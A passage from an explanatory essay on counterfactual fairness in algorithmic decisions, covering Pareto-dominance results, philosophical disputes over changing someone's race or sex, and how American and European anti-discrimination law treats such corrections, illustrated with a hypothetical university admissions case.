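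The equivalences also assume faithfulness, which means that no causal influences cancel exactly. Silva's standardised score violates that assumption, since subtracting the group's mean cancels the influence of sex on the average score. Anthis and Veitch suggest that institutions could use existing tools for group fairness to achieve counterfactual fairness, but a tool that adjusts scores until the groups match can produce the kind of cancellation that their theorem excludes. It is therefore safer to use a group test to detect an unfair predictor than to prove that a predictor is fair.

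### Whether fair decisions leave people worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues raise a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They accept the definition and examine the decisions that follow from it. In their example, a college with a limited number of places values an applicant with record x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ·[belongs to the target group].

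The number λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduates and larger for someone who also wants a more diverse student body. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy offers no more places and everyone prefers it, whatever their λ. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactually fair policies are almost always strongly Pareto dominated.

1. The decision-makers disagree about the weight of diversity, but they agree about who is worth admitting at all and about the order of applicants within each group.
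2. The only policies that are not dominated therefore admit people above a cut-off, with a separate cut-off for each group.
3. Once the number of places is fixed, choosing one group's cut-off determines the other's. Fairness imposes further conditions, and two cut-offs can meet them all only by coincidence.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare among possible populations as darts that land on the exact centre point of a target.

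In the accompanying simulation, a committee can admit half of 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belong to the target group. Members of that group have had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their preparation and their test scores. The committee sees only each applicant's race and test score. The best policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance of admission. Another policy would produce more graduates and admit more of the target group than this lottery does.

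A second theorem explains the lottery. If the counterparts of the applicants with the best chance of admission could have any test score, fairness requires the counterparts' average chance to equal that best chance. No one's chance can be higher, so every counterpart must have the best chance. The same reasoning, starting from the counterparts, shows that everybody has the same chance. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no influence on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

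This result depends on a detail of the simulated test. With E for educational opportunities and M for preparation, the test score is

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E·M + 7·luck.

Moving a person out of the target group raises E and M by one each, which adds 9 + E + M points. The committee cannot see E or M, so it does not know how many points to add. Without the term E·M, the move would add eight points for everyone, and two cut-offs eight points apart would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception for constant shifts but expect it to be rare in practice. The lottery argument also does not apply to methods that keep people's ranks, since these assign each person a single counterpart.

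The university's case is one of the exceptions because the theorem requires a person's value to the college and their counterpart's to vary at least partly independently. With one test score and a constant shift, each determines the other. Suppose the university has 300 places and 600 applicants, with 100 women and 100 men at each of the three levels of preparation. Admitting people by the original scores gives about 258 graduates and 100 women. Admitting them by the fair scores, with a draw among those tied at a preparation of 55, gives about 241 graduates and 150 women. No other policy with 300 places can improve on the fair-score policy in one of these numbers without doing worse on the other. Someone who cares only about graduates will prefer the original scores, while someone for whom λ exceeds 0.354 will prefer the fair ones.

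The theorem also covers only preferences about the number of graduates and diversity. It therefore does not cover the preferences of an admissions officer who believes that coaching should not decide who gets a place, even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues openly judge policies by their consequences.

Silva insists on distinguishing predictions, such as scores, from decisions. A prediction concerns one applicant, while a decision allocates scarce places among competing applicants and may serve other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. The dominance theorem constrains only decisions, so a university can compute fair scores and then set separate cut-offs to increase diversity, although its decisions may then no longer be counterfactually fair. The lottery argument, however, applies equally to scores, so in the simulated college, any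 exactly fair score computed from race and test results would be the same for everyone.

Silva also considers the risk to the applicant. The woman with 55 points has a 37.8% chance of finishing, whatever her corrected score. If the conditions that held her back at school continue at university, she may lose time and money by being admitted on a score of 0.554. Silva suggests that an institution could use the ordinary prediction to filter out extreme cases and rank the rest by the fair score. But Silva mostly proposes institutional changes, with public funds or tax incentives sharing a borrower's risk and struggling students able to transfer easily to a more suitable programme. The fair score may be a reason to offer her a place, but it doesn't predict how she will do, so she also needs to know the ordinary prediction, and a university that hides it withholds information she needs.

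### What it means to change someone's race or sex

All these arguments assume that "if she had been a man" describes something definite. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob, an invented Black defendant whom a court classifies as high-risk. The White version of Bob might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Each version could have a different criminal record and therefore a different score. Anthis and Veitch do not try to choose between these versions.

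Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that there is a more basic problem than vagueness. Causal models assume modularity, which means that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, this would let an analyst change which departments women choose without changing the meaning of "sex" or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this is possible because, in their view, sex as a social category partly consists of such patterns, including the association of mathematics with men.

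They explain the idea with religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead of Mass, a modular diagram would show "Catholic" as the same category with one effect altered, but the category itself would have changed.

One could object that sex in the diagram refers only to a bodily trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond with the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants out of dislike for their attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. A model that reduces sex to a trait like earlobes therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination objectionable. They propose replacing diagrams of what a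 category causes with diagrams of what constitutes it.

The objection is strongest for broad features such as career aims. It is weaker for the university's coaching, because a school could cancel a coaching course without changing what it is to be a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide which features belong to a category, and a university would have to settle that before applying their argument.

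Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. If sceptics are right that races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If social constructivists are right that race is a product of history and power, one cannot separate it from that history and assign it a new value. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the remaining view, that race is a biological property, as scientifically outdated. They add that there is no neutral way to decide which possible world is most similar to ours, so two analysts can disagree about whether a counterfactual is true.

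Part of their criticism is mistaken, because they describe counterfactual fairness as requiring everything else about a person to stay the same, which is true only of attribute-flip averaging. The elimination is also too quick. Silva objects to arguments that conclude that no aspect of race can be a cause because no single intervention changes every aspect of it.

One reply is to study the effect of perceived race or sex instead of the actual trait, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. This also makes it clear when the supposed change takes place. For example, a researcher can change the name on a job application and leave the rest alone. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that one must still say what race is before one can say what people perceive. Even so, researchers can carry out the experiment.

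The drawback is a narrower conclusion. If the university changes only the applicant's sex as it appears to the classifier, the woman keeps her 55 points, as in attribute-flip averaging. To include the effect of coaching, the university would have to make the change earlier, when a teacher saw a girl and did not offer her a place on the course.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can manipulate. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) turns this into a formal model in which changing somebody's race means changing some of these elements. It also answers the modularity objection. If race reinforces the social positions that go with it, it does so over time, so a model can treat those future positions as effects of race rather than parts of it. But changing different elements gives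 different counterparts, so somebody has to choose which elements the correction changes, such as a person's name, neighbourhood or family income.

Two further positions give up more. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace what earlier circumstances would have had to differ. This avoids assuming modularity for social categories, but the person's background factors may change, so the result is not a counterpart in Kusner and colleagues' sense. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* holds that race often fails to meet the conditions for calling something a cause, and that withholding judgment is reasonable.

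The university can explain its correction without settling these disputes. It can tell the man with 55 points that the correction removes the effect of coaching, which is worth ten points, and he can check and contest that claim. Telling him that the woman would have had 65 points "as a man" raises the philosophical difficulties without explaining anything more. A lender that corrects for race as a whole, without naming the influences it removes, cannot give this kind of explanation.

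### Using the attribute under American and European law

The man with 55 points may also have a legal complaint. If the university entered him as a woman and changed nothing else, his score would rise from 0.341 to 0.554.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* describes criteria like counterfactual fairness as a formal version of the legal concept of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Anthis and Veitch also see the idea in American case law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity between groups was not enough to prove discrimination, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) it used a "but-for" test of causation. But a but-for test of the university's own conduct changes the applicant's sex and keeps his actual test result. This resembles the attribute-flip comparison,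 which the corrected scores fail.

In employment law, the conflict is explicit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that it covers cases where sex was one of several motivating factors. In 1991 Congress added a clause that bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an employer's classifier counts as such a test, that wording describes most of the corrections in the preceding sections. The 1991 law also lets people challenge practices that harm a group without business necessity, but in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court limited how far an employer may take race into account to avoid such a challenge. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give these challenges low priority,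 but did not repeal the statute.

Lenders face a similar obstacle. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prevents them from asking applicants about race or sex and from considering either in a credit decision. Mortgage lenders must collect this information for monitoring, so they could use it to audit a classifier, but they generally still couldn't use it to compute each applicant's score.

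In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that took race into account. It still allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives, provided the university judged them as individuals. Title IX bars sex discrimination in admissions to graduate and professional schools and to most public undergraduate colleges, but not to private undergraduate colleges. A correction that adds ten points to every woman's test score would be hard to defend wherever this ban applies.

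European law regulates the use of data separately from the treatment of people. The General Data Protection Regulation allows the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. It does not restrict data on sex in this way, so a European university could record sex more easily than ethnicity.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. Their providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The exception suits a provider who needs ethnicity to estimate a causal model or audit scores, but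 it fits poorly with a correction that needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this exception with a broader one, so the current consolidated text may differ from the 2024 wording.

Even where the law permits processing data about a sensitive attribute, it may forbid treating people differently because of it. Under a 2004 European directive, using sex as a factor must not lead to different insurance premiums for individuals, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption from that rule in the *Test-Achats* case. If the car insurer's sensitive attribute were sex instead of race, its counterfactually fair price would be different for a woman and a man with the same car, which the rule forbids. Attribute-flip averaging would give them the same price, but would leave in place whatever influence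 sex had on the choice of car.

The methods therefore carry different legal risks. Attribute-flip averaging and Russell and colleagues' method need the attribute during training but not the applicant's own value during scoring. Averaging with a counterpart and correcting the features need the attribute at both stages. Where the law forbids using an applicant's sex in scoring, the university cannot simply leave it out, because no score that uses only the test result can be counterfactually fair and still reward better results.

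The university could, however, ask each applicant whether they had been coached. Subtracting ten points from the results of those who say yes gives everyone's preparation, which is all that the fair score depends on. The woman with 55 points and the coached man with 65 would both get 0.554, as before, and the university would not need to know either applicant's sex. A court might still treat the question as a stand-in for sex, since in this invented world all the men and none of the women would answer yes.
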